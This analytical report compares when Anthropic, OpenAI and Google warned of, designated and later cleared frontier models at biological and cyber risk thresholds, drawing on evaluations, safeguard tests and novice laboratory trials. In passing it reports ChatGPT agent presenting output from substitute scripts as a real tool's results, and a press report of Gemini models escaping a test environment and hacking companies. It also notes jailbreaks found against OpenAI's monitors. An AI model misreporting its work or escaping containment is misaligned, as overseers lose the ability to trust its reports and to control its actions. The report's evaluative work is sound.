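Anthropic said at launch that it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might return it to ASL-2 safeguards, but it appears never to have done so. It released Opus 4.1, an incremental update, on August 5, 2025, and Sonnet 4.5 in September, both with ASL-3 safeguards. In its Transparency Hub entry for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic (2026) states that it had not determined whether Opus 4, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5 had definitively passed the threshold. It has since retired Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, so it no longer has to decide whether to lower their safeguards.

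Anthropic could still clear smaller models. In October 2025, it released Claude Haiku 4.5 with ASL-2 safeguards, partly because the model performed below Sonnet 4 in most categories. Sonnet 4 had become a benchmark for later decisions, so if Anthropic had wrongly cleared it in May, the company might have repeated the error in October.

On February 24, 2026, a year to the day after its forecast, Anthropic announced a new version of its policy in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The post describes biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". It says that the company's models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, but that those results were not strong evidence of either low or high risk. Anthropic had also supported a laboratory trial with novices, whose results it found ambiguous too. It added that such trials take so long that more powerful models are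 available by the time they finish.

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments and other companies to act. Its uncertainty about Opus 4 was enough reason to protect its own models, but made "a weak external case" for others to do the same. A finding that Opus 4 was dangerous might have been more persuasive, even if it had come later.

### The successor threshold

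Under the new policy, Anthropic assesses models against a threshold called CB-1, which largely corresponds to CBRN-3. Like CBRN-3, CB-1 concerns significant help to people with basic technical training, but according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, it covers only chemical or biological weapons that have "serious potential for catastrophic damage".

CB-1 omits radiological and nuclear weapons, but this makes little practical difference to Opus 4 because Anthropic's own tests in 2025 concentrated on biology. The condition about catastrophic damage may make CB-1 slightly harder to reach than CBRN-3. A model that meets CB-1 would therefore almost certainly have met CBRN-3, and a model that falls just short of CB-1 might also have met CBRN-3.

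Anthropic defined the CBRN-3 threshold inconsistently. Its report on the safeguards defined it as significant help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" CBRN weapons, while the system card referred to both creating or obtaining them and deploying them. Under the first, looser definition, enough help with acquisition would meet the threshold by itself. Because the uplift trial tested acquisition, there is more reason under that definition to think that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

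The earliest model listed in Anthropic's Transparency Hub as deployed "under CB-1 capabilities" is Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. Anthropic may have begun using the category sooner, since it later wrote that it was treating Sonnet 5 the same way as earlier models such as Sonnet 4.6, released in February. In the Opus 4.7 entry, Anthropic supports the label with findings that the model could save even experts substantial time and could connect information across fields in ways relevant to catastrophic biological weapons. However, the entry contains no finding that the model would significantly help people with only basic training, which is what CB-1 requires.

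Two entries from June 2026 come closer to a confirmation. Anthropic wrote that it thought Sonnet 5 was "capable of significantly helping" people with basic technical backgrounds produce known weapons, though it called its treatment of the model conservative. It also wrote that Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, had abilities in areas such as biology that exceeded its safety thresholds. Anthropic was more doubtful in the July entry for Opus 5, where it wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" the threshold. It repeated the point for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. For Opus 5.5, also released that month, Anthropic said it was treating the model as having the capability because it was about as capable as models it had already treated that way.

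The June statements are therefore too weak to count as confirmation. Even if they did count, they would show only that some model had crossed the threshold by June 2026, not whether Opus 4 had crossed it before the designation. More than a year after designating Opus 4, Anthropic was still making precautionary designations, now for much stronger models.

### The lead time

Anthropic's February forecast gave 87 days' notice of the designation. The forecast was unusually specific, because it concerned the next model and a defined set of safeguards. It was also hedged, since a "substantial probability" that a model "may" need safeguards would not have been wrong even if Anthropic had clearly ruled out the capability in Opus 4. Anthropic showed foresight more clearly by acting on the forecast and having safeguards to deploy in May.

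The lead time has three possible ranges.

| First Anthropic model to cross CBRN-3 | L, in days |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet or an earlier model | −87 or lower |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 or a later model | +75 or higher |

The first row is open-ended because 3.7 Sonnet performed about as well in the February trials as its predecessor, an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If 3.7 Sonnet had crossed the threshold, the earlier model may well have crossed it too, and the designation would have been even later.

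However, this is the least likely of the three. On the same rubric, uplift rose from 1.53× for 3.7 Sonnet to 2.53× for Opus 4, and outside experts noticed a qualitative difference. That looks like a real change in the models, and it makes the February rule-out more credible than the original scores did. Some doubt remains because the original scores were in the middle of Anthropic's scale, and because the company's confidence depended on a rubric that Deloitte later revised.

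Choosing between zero and a positive lead time is harder. Opus 4's score on the first virology task favors zero. The critical errors in every participant's plan favor a positive lead time, as does a virology trial of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. People working with that model made fewer critical mistakes than people working alone but still could not fully succeed. This isn't decisive, because CBRN-3 requires significant help, which a novice can receive and still fail.

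If a model did cross the threshold later, the lead time could be anything from 75 days, if it was Opus 4.1, to more than 300, if it was Opus 4.7. A very long lead would not count in Anthropic's favor. The company next recorded a comprehensive assessment for Opus 4.5, in November 2025. If a good warning requires a model to cross the threshold by that assessment, and none had, the Opus 4 designation was a false alarm, though Anthropic had good reason to raise it.

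A lead time of zero could also occur despite a mistake. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4, but with ordinary safeguards. If both models had crossed the threshold, anyone could have used a dangerous model under those safeguards, yet the crossing date would still be May 22 and L would still be zero. The formula counts the designation of Opus 4 but not the mistaken clearance of Sonnet 4.

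New trials with novices, starting with 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, could narrow the range. But Anthropic has retired both models, along with Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, so outside researchers can no longer run such trials without its help.

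## ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI warned that its models were close to the "High" threshold almost five months before it gave any of them a designation. The warning came in the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety report on a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", and that it expected them to cross that line "in the near future".

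| Date in 2025 | Release or statement | OpenAI's position on biology |
|---|---|---|
| February 25 | Report on deep research | Below High, but "on the cusp" |
| April 16 | o3, a reasoning model | Below High, but "on the cusp" |
| June 18 | Blog post on biology | o3 still below High, upcoming models expected to reach it |
| July 17 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High without "definitive evidence" |
| August 7 | GPT-5 | Treated as High without "definitive evidence", and "remains on the cusp" |

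The designation came late if deep research or o3 had already crossed the threshold. OpenAI published little to show that they hadn't, and the agent was only slightly better than o3 on most of its tests.

### What the tests of the agent found

ChatGPT agent combines deep research with Operator, which uses websites through a browser. It can also run code. OpenAI ran many of the biology tests on a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer requests that the public product would refuse.

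The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, some of which relied on images. That test could no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones, because even the much older GPT-4o beat the human average of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, the agent scored highest of the models OpenAI tested, but below both the median score of 19 PhD scientists (42%) and their consensus score (54%). On a third set of questions, about knowledge people usually gain only by working in a laboratory, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%, but none reached the consensus score of 80%.

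Stronger evidence came from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that tested the agent for OpenAI. Its staff found that the agent did about as well as o3 on most tasks, but better on those that required finding and comparing several sources. They thought this gave it some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

To measure the difference, SecureBio chose ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The sample is so small that an agent with o3's 15% chance on each question would still get four or more right about one time in 20. SecureBio also selected the questions to show this kind of improvement, so the result indicates where the agent had improved but not by how much overall. The agent also failed on 15 hard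 virology questions that o3 usually failed.

SecureBio's practical tasks gave similarly uneven results. The agent partly succeeded in a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen, and got past an error that had tended to stop earlier models. But when it could not install a protein-design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours probing the agent and found that it could handle background, experimental design and protocols in one session, whereas earlier models had needed more separate requests.

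OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. On average they rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could save days of research and would most benefit graduate students and scientists from neighboring fields, who already have laboratory experience.

Their judgment of novices was less clear. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and critical judgment, and the agent's mistakes could cost even a semi-experienced person months of work and thousands of dollars. However, the experts also saw a real threat from a resourceful novice who was willing to persist. The High threshold concerns someone much like that undergraduate and requires only meaningful help, so the experts' comments are compatible with either answer. (OpenAI also gave novices quizzes with and without the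 agent, but it left the safeguards on, so the scores describe the protected product and not the model's underlying ability.)

### Small steps across an unknown line

OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the threshold, and the agent was a little better. OpenAI did not base the designation on any single result. It reasoned that each recent gain might look minor, but that "steps like these can move the model across the High capability threshold".

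This reasoning guards against the mistake of comparing each model only with the one before and clearing it whenever the difference is small. A developer that does this can go from a harmless model to a dangerous one without ever making a designation.

But the argument counts against OpenAI as evidence about timing. In the invented troubleshooting test, novices begin to succeed at some unknown score between 50 and 90. Suppose every score in that range is equally likely to be the threshold, and a developer releases models scoring 62, 66 and 70. It clears the first two, then designates the third because the small gains have added up.

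The chance that the designated model has crossed the line is 20 in 40, or 50%. There is a 40% chance that the model scoring 66 had already crossed it. That leaves a 10% chance that the designated model was the first to cross, in which case the lead time would be zero.

So when a developer designates a model because small steps add up, the least likely lead time is zero, which would mean that this model is the one that crossed the threshold. More likely, the threshold is still ahead or an earlier model has already crossed it. To avoid that conclusion, the developer has to show that the latest step was larger than it looked, in some way that matters to a novice.

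### The doubt about o3

Critics objected after the launch that OpenAI had never ruled out the danger for o3 either. OpenAI's published case for clearing o3 was short. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and determined that o3 was below High. OpenAI said that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but that this risk was limited because such experts already know a great deal. It repeated its February warning about novices almost word for word. It did not explain which results would have changed its decision.

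The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, produced the most awkward result for OpenAI. The test's developers report that o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists, even though each expert answered questions matched to their own specialty. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), SecureBio reports average scores of 42.0% for o3 and 22.6% for the human experts.

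The questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and exclude explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a later model, describes the test as measuring "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". On such questions, a novice using o3 could get written advice that is better than what most virologists would give. The novice would still have to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and carry out the advice by hand. The score is a serious reason to doubt the rule-out, but doesn't refute it.

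OpenAI's test on published protocols raises a smaller doubt. In April, a helpful-only version of o3 with web access scored 43%, just above the median expert, but OpenAI cleared the model. By July, OpenAI had lowered that score after further work to remove contamination, which occurs when a model can find a test's answers online. The agent scored below the median expert on the same test, yet OpenAI gave it the designation.

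The treatment of GPT-5 is even harder to reconcile with the April decision. SecureBio compared o3 with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5, on four sets of questions.

| Test | o3, cleared in April | gpt-5-thinking, treated as High in August | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 42.0% | 41.4% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 58.3% | 53.7% | 30.8% |
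| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% | 48.0% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 44.1% | 47.6% | not reported |

SecureBio's staff also probed the helpful-only versions of the two models by hand and found them broadly similar. These versions scored 0.825 and 0.830 on a long exercise in designing DNA for virology work. Yet OpenAI put one model below the threshold and treated the other as above it.

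OpenAI wrote that it was treating gpt-5-thinking as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable. If it had applied the same policy in April, it would have designated o3 as High 92 days before ChatGPT agent.

### What can be said for OpenAI

The agent's skill with sources is the best reason to think that it differed from o3 in a way that mattered. A novice may find it harder to work out which of many obscure papers to trust, and how their methods fit together, than to answer a well-posed virology question. If so, the agent improved on o3 by more than its virology scores suggest, and the designation may have come at the right time.

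This defense works better for o3 than for deep research. OpenAI had already built deep research to work through large numbers of websites, and the agent inherited that ability. SecureBio reported the agent's scores against o3's, so they don't show how much of the improvement came after February.

OpenAI had also protected o3 more heavily than its rules required. Before releasing o3, it added a monitor, a separate reasoning model that could block dangerous answers about biology or chemistry. When OpenAI tested the blocking rules on 309 conversations that red-teamers had flagged as unsafe, the rules missed four. In June, OpenAI wrote that it had put initial versions of its full biological safeguards on o3 and many other current models, and had used the experience to improve the safeguards. So even if o3 was dangerous, it had some safeguards during those 92 days.

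It is hard to know how well the safeguards worked. The test of the monitor did not include attackers who change tactics after being blocked. The UK government's AI Security Institute began attacking the safeguards while OpenAI was running an earlier version of them on o3. Over four rounds it found seven universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. All seven also worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched them.

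The agent's safeguards were stronger in at least one respect. On difficult prompts written by red-teamers with relevant PhDs, its training alone produced safe responses 88% of the time, compared with 78% for o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside o3. OpenAI also checked all of the agent's traffic with a fast classifier that identified biology content and a slower model that assessed whether the content was dangerous.

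Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that even one failure in 100,000 would be too many and that the company needed "near perfection". The slower model caught 84% of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test, so OpenAI was relying on several imperfect layers and on banning persistent offenders.

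### The open-weight model

In August 2025, OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, modify and run. OpenAI's monitors and account bans do not work on copies running on other people's computers, so the company could not respond to doubt about this model's capability as it had with the agent, and needed to rule the capability out.

OpenAI reported that the default model did not reach the scores it used as signs of High capability. However, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) explains that a malicious user could train an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI therefore trained its own version to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach High capability.

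METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for catastrophic risks, reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions about drawing out the model's abilities or adding tests, and the suggestions had to be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR's involvement makes the testing more credible, but a review this limited is not an independent finding that the model was below High.

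One AI safety researcher who examined the results doubted that they ruled out High capability. The researcher accepted that gpt-oss-120b was not much more dangerous than other open-weight models. But the High threshold is an absolute level of help to a novice, so a model that only matches its competitors could still exceed it. The researcher guessed that gpt-oss-120b had about a 25% chance of turning out to meet the threshold, and that o3 had a 35% chance. Someone can therefore find OpenAI's evidence inadequate and still think that its rule-outs were probably correct.

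The release makes one part of the dispute easier to settle. Outside researchers can still run a trial with novices using gpt-oss-120b, whereas OpenAI controls access to o3 and to the helpful-only versions of its other models. If novices succeeded with gpt-oss-120b, which seemed close to o3 in ability, the rule-out of o3 would look much weaker. Failure would be weaker evidence about o3, because gpt-oss-120b may be less capable in practice than its test scores suggest.

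The score would also be perverse if OpenAI's rule-out was mistaken and gpt-oss-120b was its first model to cross the threshold. The agent's designation would then have come before the crossing, so it would have a positive lead time. OpenAI would get credit for an early warning even though it had released a dangerous model that it could never recall.

### The lead time

OpenAI gave 142 days' notice of the designation, counting from the deep research report, compared with Anthropic's 87. But OpenAI's warning was vaguer, because it named neither a model nor a date, whereas Anthropic had written about its next model. OpenAI also described its models as on the cusp of the threshold in February, April and August, and a warning that applies to every release for more than five months gives little idea of when a model will reach the threshold.

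The June statement was more specific. Heidecke told Axios that OpenAI expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High, but gave no timeframe. Counting from that day, OpenAI gave only 29 days' notice. OpenAI was probably testing the agent by then, so the statement may have reflected what the company was already seeing.

| First OpenAI model to cross High | L, in days |
|---|---|
| Deep research or an earlier model | below −142 |
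| o3 | −92 |
| ChatGPT agent | 0 |
| GPT-5 or a later model | +21 or higher |

The figure for deep research is a limit because OpenAI had launched the tool to Pro subscribers before it published the February report. GPT-5 is not a second case because OpenAI applied the same decision to it.

Nor did GPT-5 bring confirmation. OpenAI wrote that the model was still on the cusp, which implies that it had not yet crossed.

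o3 and gpt-5-thinking performed so similarly in biology that they were probably on the same side of the threshold. If both were above it, the lead time is −92 days or lower, and OpenAI was wrong about o3 in April and about GPT-5 in August. If both were below it, the agent may still have crossed it through its skill with sources, which would make the lead time zero. If the agent did not cross it, the lead time is well above 21 days, because the first model to cross must have come after GPT-5. A lead time of exactly 21 days is unlikely, since it would require GPT-5 to have crossed the threshold when o3 had not.

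OpenAI's own judgment supports the view that both o3 and ChatGPT agent were below the threshold. The practical obstacles that the experts described also support it, although they bear more on whether an attempt would succeed than on whether the model gives meaningful help. The virology scores and OpenAI's thin explanation for clearing o3 are evidence against it. On this evidence, a late designation is less likely than not, but it is a more serious possibility than it was for Anthropic, which could show a clear jump in uplift between the model it cleared and the one it designated.

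OpenAI's next full round of tests came 21 days later with GPT-5, which the company judged to be still short of High. Unless the agent itself had crossed the threshold, no OpenAI model had reached it by then, so a strict scorer might call the designation a false alarm. But three weeks is too short a period to judge any warning fairly, and OpenAI had predicted only that the threshold was near.

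## Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Google's alert thresholds

Google designated Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on August 1, 2025, 15 days after OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent. In November, Google announced that it had concluded from further analysis that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic never reached such a finding about Claude Opus 4, so Google's case comes closer to establishing whether the designated model had the capability, although Google redefined the threshold between August and November.

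An alert alone does not amount to a precautionary designation. A model can trigger an alert while Google remains confident that the critical level is some way off, as happened in cybersecurity with Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before Deep Think. Deep Think's CBRN alert was a precautionary designation because Google DeepMind also wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level.

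### Fifteen experts

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Google tests its most powerful models at regular intervals, but it ran the full set of tests on Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

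Deep Think also beat every earlier Gemini model on the biology and chemistry question sets that Google reported. Its answers to open-ended questions were often more detailed than earlier models' answers and sometimes more accurate, but they did not reliably get a person through all the difficult steps of an attack.

Google based the alert mainly on expert opinion, together with the model's general abilities. Eight internal and seven external specialists worked through attack scenarios to identify what an attacker with few resources would need. They then estimated how much the model would raise that attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the attacker's chances without the model, but thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

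Google published less evidence for Deep Think than Anthropic did for Opus 4. Anthropic published both its uplift result and its limit, so outsiders could see how close Opus 4 came to the limit. Google did not publish the experts' estimates or the result that would have put Deep Think at the critical level, and it withheld the scenarios to prevent misuse.

Experts may also overrate a model's value to novices, because an expert can tell which of its answers to trust. Outside groups that tested Deep Think found that its responses varied and sometimes contained errors only a specialist would notice, though these results were still interim at launch. The same groups had generally found that earlier Gemini models could not turn their knowledge into complete, error-free protocols.

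Google launched Deep Think with safeguards anyway. It trained and filtered the model to withhold dangerous help, and limited how much each person could use it. An automated system flagged suspicious use for human reviewers, who included weapons specialists, and Google could disable the accounts of people it caught misusing the model. Before the launch, an internal council reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards had dealt with the risk.

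The monitoring ran after the model had answered, so it could not stop a dangerous response. Google reasoned that making a weapon takes a long time and many conversations, which gives reviewers repeated chances to notice. That is plausible for a novice who needs help throughout, but less plausible for someone who needs help with only one step. Google published no success rates for any of these defenses in the model card.

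### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the thin buffer

Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not crossed the critical level. If it had, the designation would have come late. The model had not reached the CBRN alert threshold either, since Google DeepMind later identified Deep Think as the first model to do so.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available on June 17, 2025, 45 days before the Deep Think designation. But people had been using it since late March, when Google launched it without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) reported at the time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May, still put off the detailed technical report until after general availability. If the March version was already capable enough, March is the better crossing date, and the designation would be about 130 days late. However, Google revised the model during the spring, so a later version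 could have been the first to cross the level.

Google's safety buffer rests on the assumption, stated in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), that if a model does not trigger the alert, nothing Google develops before the next regular tests will reach the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not trigger the CBRN alert, but a few months later Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level. On the evidence Google had in August, the buffer was therefore not enough to support that assumption.

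Google made up for this by testing Deep Think because of its unusual abilities. If it had relied on the buffer and waited for the next regular round of tests, it might have released the model with ordinary safeguards.

It is also somewhat unclear how different the two models were for an attacker. Part of Deep Think's advantage came from extra computation on each question, and a patient user could have asked Gemini 2.5 Pro the same question many times. However, a novice would have struggled to pick out the best answer, and Google had also given Deep Think additional training. This uncertainty makes the clearance of Gemini 2.5 Pro a little less secure but gives little reason to reverse it.

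### How the CBRN alert went away

Google has released several stronger models since Deep Think. The table gives Google's findings on the main ones, ending with Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on September 30, 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

| Model | CBRN uplift 1 | Cyber uplift 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Below the alert threshold | Alert, but critical level not reached |
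| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert; critical level not ruled out until November | Alert, but critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Below the alert threshold | Alert, but critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Below the alert threshold | Alert, but critical level not reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 | Possibly approaching the critical level, for biology | Possibly approaching the critical level |

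The CBRN alert stopped with Gemini 3 Pro, which is strange because that model was no worse at biology than Deep Think. It did notably better on questions about cloning and about as well on troubleshooting virology experiments. But the experts who tested it found that it gave minimal uplift to attackers with low to medium resources, mostly by saving them time.

This is partly because Google had changed the definition of CBRN uplift 1. Google DeepMind dates version 3.0 of its framework to September 22, 2025, 52 days after the designation. The August definition was based on a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. From September, the term meant help to low- or medium-resourced actors that caused "additional expected harm at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios.

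Expected harm depends on how likely an attack is to happen and succeed, and on how much damage it would do. A model could therefore make a novice considerably more capable and still add little expected harm, if few novices would attempt an attack or most would fail for lack of materials. Google DeepMind described the new framework as better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be so, but the new framework means the alert could have stopped without any change in what the models could do.

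In the same report, Google said its "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met" by Deep Think. It did not describe the analysis alongside that statement or say which definition of the CCL it had used. The wording suggests the August definition, because Google mentions the updated framework only in the next sentence. If Google used the new definition, Deep Think could still have crossed the threshold that applied when it was released.

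This finding is probably right, although outsiders cannot check the analysis of Deep Think itself. Google is more credible here because it gained little from the finding, having kept the safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. Outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro saved time for technically trained people but offered little to those with less training and sometimes hindered them. Google had also seen preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices that included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

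Gemini 3.1 Pro is the closest successor to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, because Google tested it for CBRN risks in Deep Think mode. In February 2026, Google DeepMind still placed it below the alert threshold. The company had called the information from Gemini 3 Pro "occasionally actionable". It called the information from Gemini 3.1 Pro "highly accurate and actionable", but said the model did not give complete enough instructions for the critical stages.

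### The cyber alert that stayed on

In August 2025, cyber uplift 1 meant enough help with high-impact attacks to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. Google tested for it with challenges in which a model had to break into a simulated computer system and retrieve hidden information. It counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in many attempts.

Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think solved four of the 12 hardest challenges in its main set, which Google had set at the level of an experienced professional. That was enough to keep the alert in place, but Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level because it struggled with the most realistic tasks.

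Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. (The older models' figure may have risen from four because Google allowed up to 200 attempts in the later tests, whereas Deep Think had 50 at each hard challenge.) Because Gemini 3 Pro solved almost every challenge, the test could no longer show that the model was below the critical level.

Google had expected this and commissioned a harder set of 13 challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro could not finish any of them. Google DeepMind could therefore rule out the critical level while keeping the alert on, whereas it had been unable to rule out the critical level for Deep Think on CBRN. Cyber evaluators can build a harder test entirely in software, but the equivalent in biology is a laboratory trial with people.

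Gemini 3.1 Pro was stronger again at cyber tasks, but Google DeepMind still found it short of the critical level after additional testing. The model was no more capable in Deep Think mode, which lets it think for longer, and it performed considerably worse in that mode once Google accounted for the cost of the extra computation.

### What Google found in Argon

Google was less certain about Argon. In the summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google DeepMind wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" cyber uplift 1 and, for biology, CBRN uplift 1. "Unmitigated" means without safeguards.

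In November 2025, Google adopted a formal label for models like Deep Think, "cannot rule out being at the CCL". Its summary for Argon, which uses the word "approaching", is weaker because a model can approach a level without reaching it. Thezvi reads the finding as a sign that Argon may have crossed key thresholds. That goes further than the quoted wording, which does not confirm a crossing in either field.

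Events outside the tests don't establish whether a model has reached cyber uplift 1 either. According to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, the Wall Street Journal reported in September that Gemini models had escaped a testing environment and hacked three companies. Hacking real companies shows practical skill, but cyber uplift 1 concerns attacks that cause severe harm, and some companies are easy to break into.

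The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* explains that Google first released Argon only to trusted cyber defenders and planned to extend it to paying customers later. If Argon does meet one of the thresholds, the crossing date is the day Google opened it to the public, which was after September 30. A cautious release therefore lengthens the measured lead time of warnings that Google gave more than a year earlier.

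### A long warning or a false alarm?

Google's cyber alert began with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company then tested Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and did not find that any of them had reached the capability level the alert warns about. If an alert is good only if a model has reached that level by the next full tests, this one had been a false alarm three times by February 2026.

Google could reply that "may" is not a prediction, and that issuing an alert too early does much less harm than issuing it too late. If Argon is the first model to cross the capability threshold, the cyber alert gave Google well over a year to prepare.

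The test scores recorded during the wait can help decide between these views, but the length of the wait can't. Suppose a test has an alert threshold of 50 and a critical level of 90. One developer's models score 52, 64, 77 and 91 in successive rounds, and another's score 52, 53, 51 and 91. Both developers get the same lead time, but only the first could see its models approaching the critical level. The second developer's scores barely changed before an unexpected jump, so its alert came early only by coincidence.

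Google's cyber results look more like the rising scores. Its models went from solving six hard challenges to solving 11 in well under a year, and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on that. Scores for each later model on the 13 complete attacks would be more informative, because Gemini 3 Pro scored zero on them. A steady climb from there would support the claim that the alert was a real, if generous, warning. But such comparisons need the same test each time, and thezvi complains that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro and sometimes with the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash, in ways that always favored Argon.

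An alert that stays on also becomes less useful with each release, because it cannot show which model is likely to reach the critical level. Under the current framework, Google DeepMind may reset the alert threshold when a model has triggered an alert but is still far from that level. This would make the next alert more informative, provided that Google publishes the change and keeps a record of when the original alert was triggered. Otherwise a developer could hide its false alarms by raising the threshold after each one.

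The CBRN alert has the opposite problem, because it lapsed. If Argon proves to be the first model across that threshold, Google could claim more than 425 days of lead time, counted from August 2025. But in November it withdrew its doubt about Deep Think, and in February it was still reporting that its best model was below the alert threshold. Anyone relying on those reports would have thought the danger had receded. The safeguards stayed in place throughout, so Google deserves credit for continuous protection, but not for warning people throughout that period.

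### The lead time

For the CBRN designation, the possible values are as follows.

| First Google model to cross CBRN uplift 1 | L, in days |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −45 from general availability, or about −130 from the March launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro or a later model | +109 or higher |

Google's November finding suggests that the lead time was positive. If Deep Think was below the critical level, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly was too. The lead time could still be 109 days, because Google judged Gemini 3 Pro against the new definition and the model might have met the old one. If it did not, the lead time is longer, and the designation was a false alarm under any standard that required a model to reach the critical level by the next full tests.

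Google announced the CBRN alert in the same document as the designation, so the alert gave the public no advance notice. Anthropic and OpenAI had no formal alert of this kind, but each had warned the public months ahead.

The cyber alert can't be scored exactly. Google never treated its 2025 models as having crossed cyber uplift 1, so there is no designation date to compare with the alert, which came some time between the March launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro and August 1. If Google's later rule-outs are correct, the alert came at least six months before any crossing. If Argon was the first model to cross, the alert came at least 14 months before, and perhaps 18. Both estimates assume that a model that met the old test of a tenfold cost reduction would also have met the new one, which Google bases on expected harm, as it does for CBRN.

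## Trials with novices using 2025 models

None of the three developers ran a laboratory trial with novices before designating its model. A later trial could in principle show when models crossed the capability threshold by identifying the first model that enabled novices to succeed.

In February 2026, two groups of researchers published trials of models from the spring and summer of 2025. One group found no clear benefit from the models, and the other found a large benefit.

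### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and current models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The models included Claude Opus 4, o3 and the Gemini 2.5 series, and the researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August.

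The five tasks used low-risk materials to imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure liquids accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA fragments into rings called plasmids, produce a harmless virus in cells, and measure a quantity of RNA. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

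The researchers' main measure, chosen before the trial began, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production). It was 5.2% with models (four people) and 6.6% with the internet alone (five people). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the percentages for single tasks, which correspond to the following numbers of people.

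| Task | With models (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 | 59 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 |
| DNA assembly | 12 | 14 |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 |
| RNA measurement | 8 | 5 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 |

The models seem to have helped most with cell culture. The difference of 11 people narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session (51 of 64 with models against 40 of 64 without). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them.

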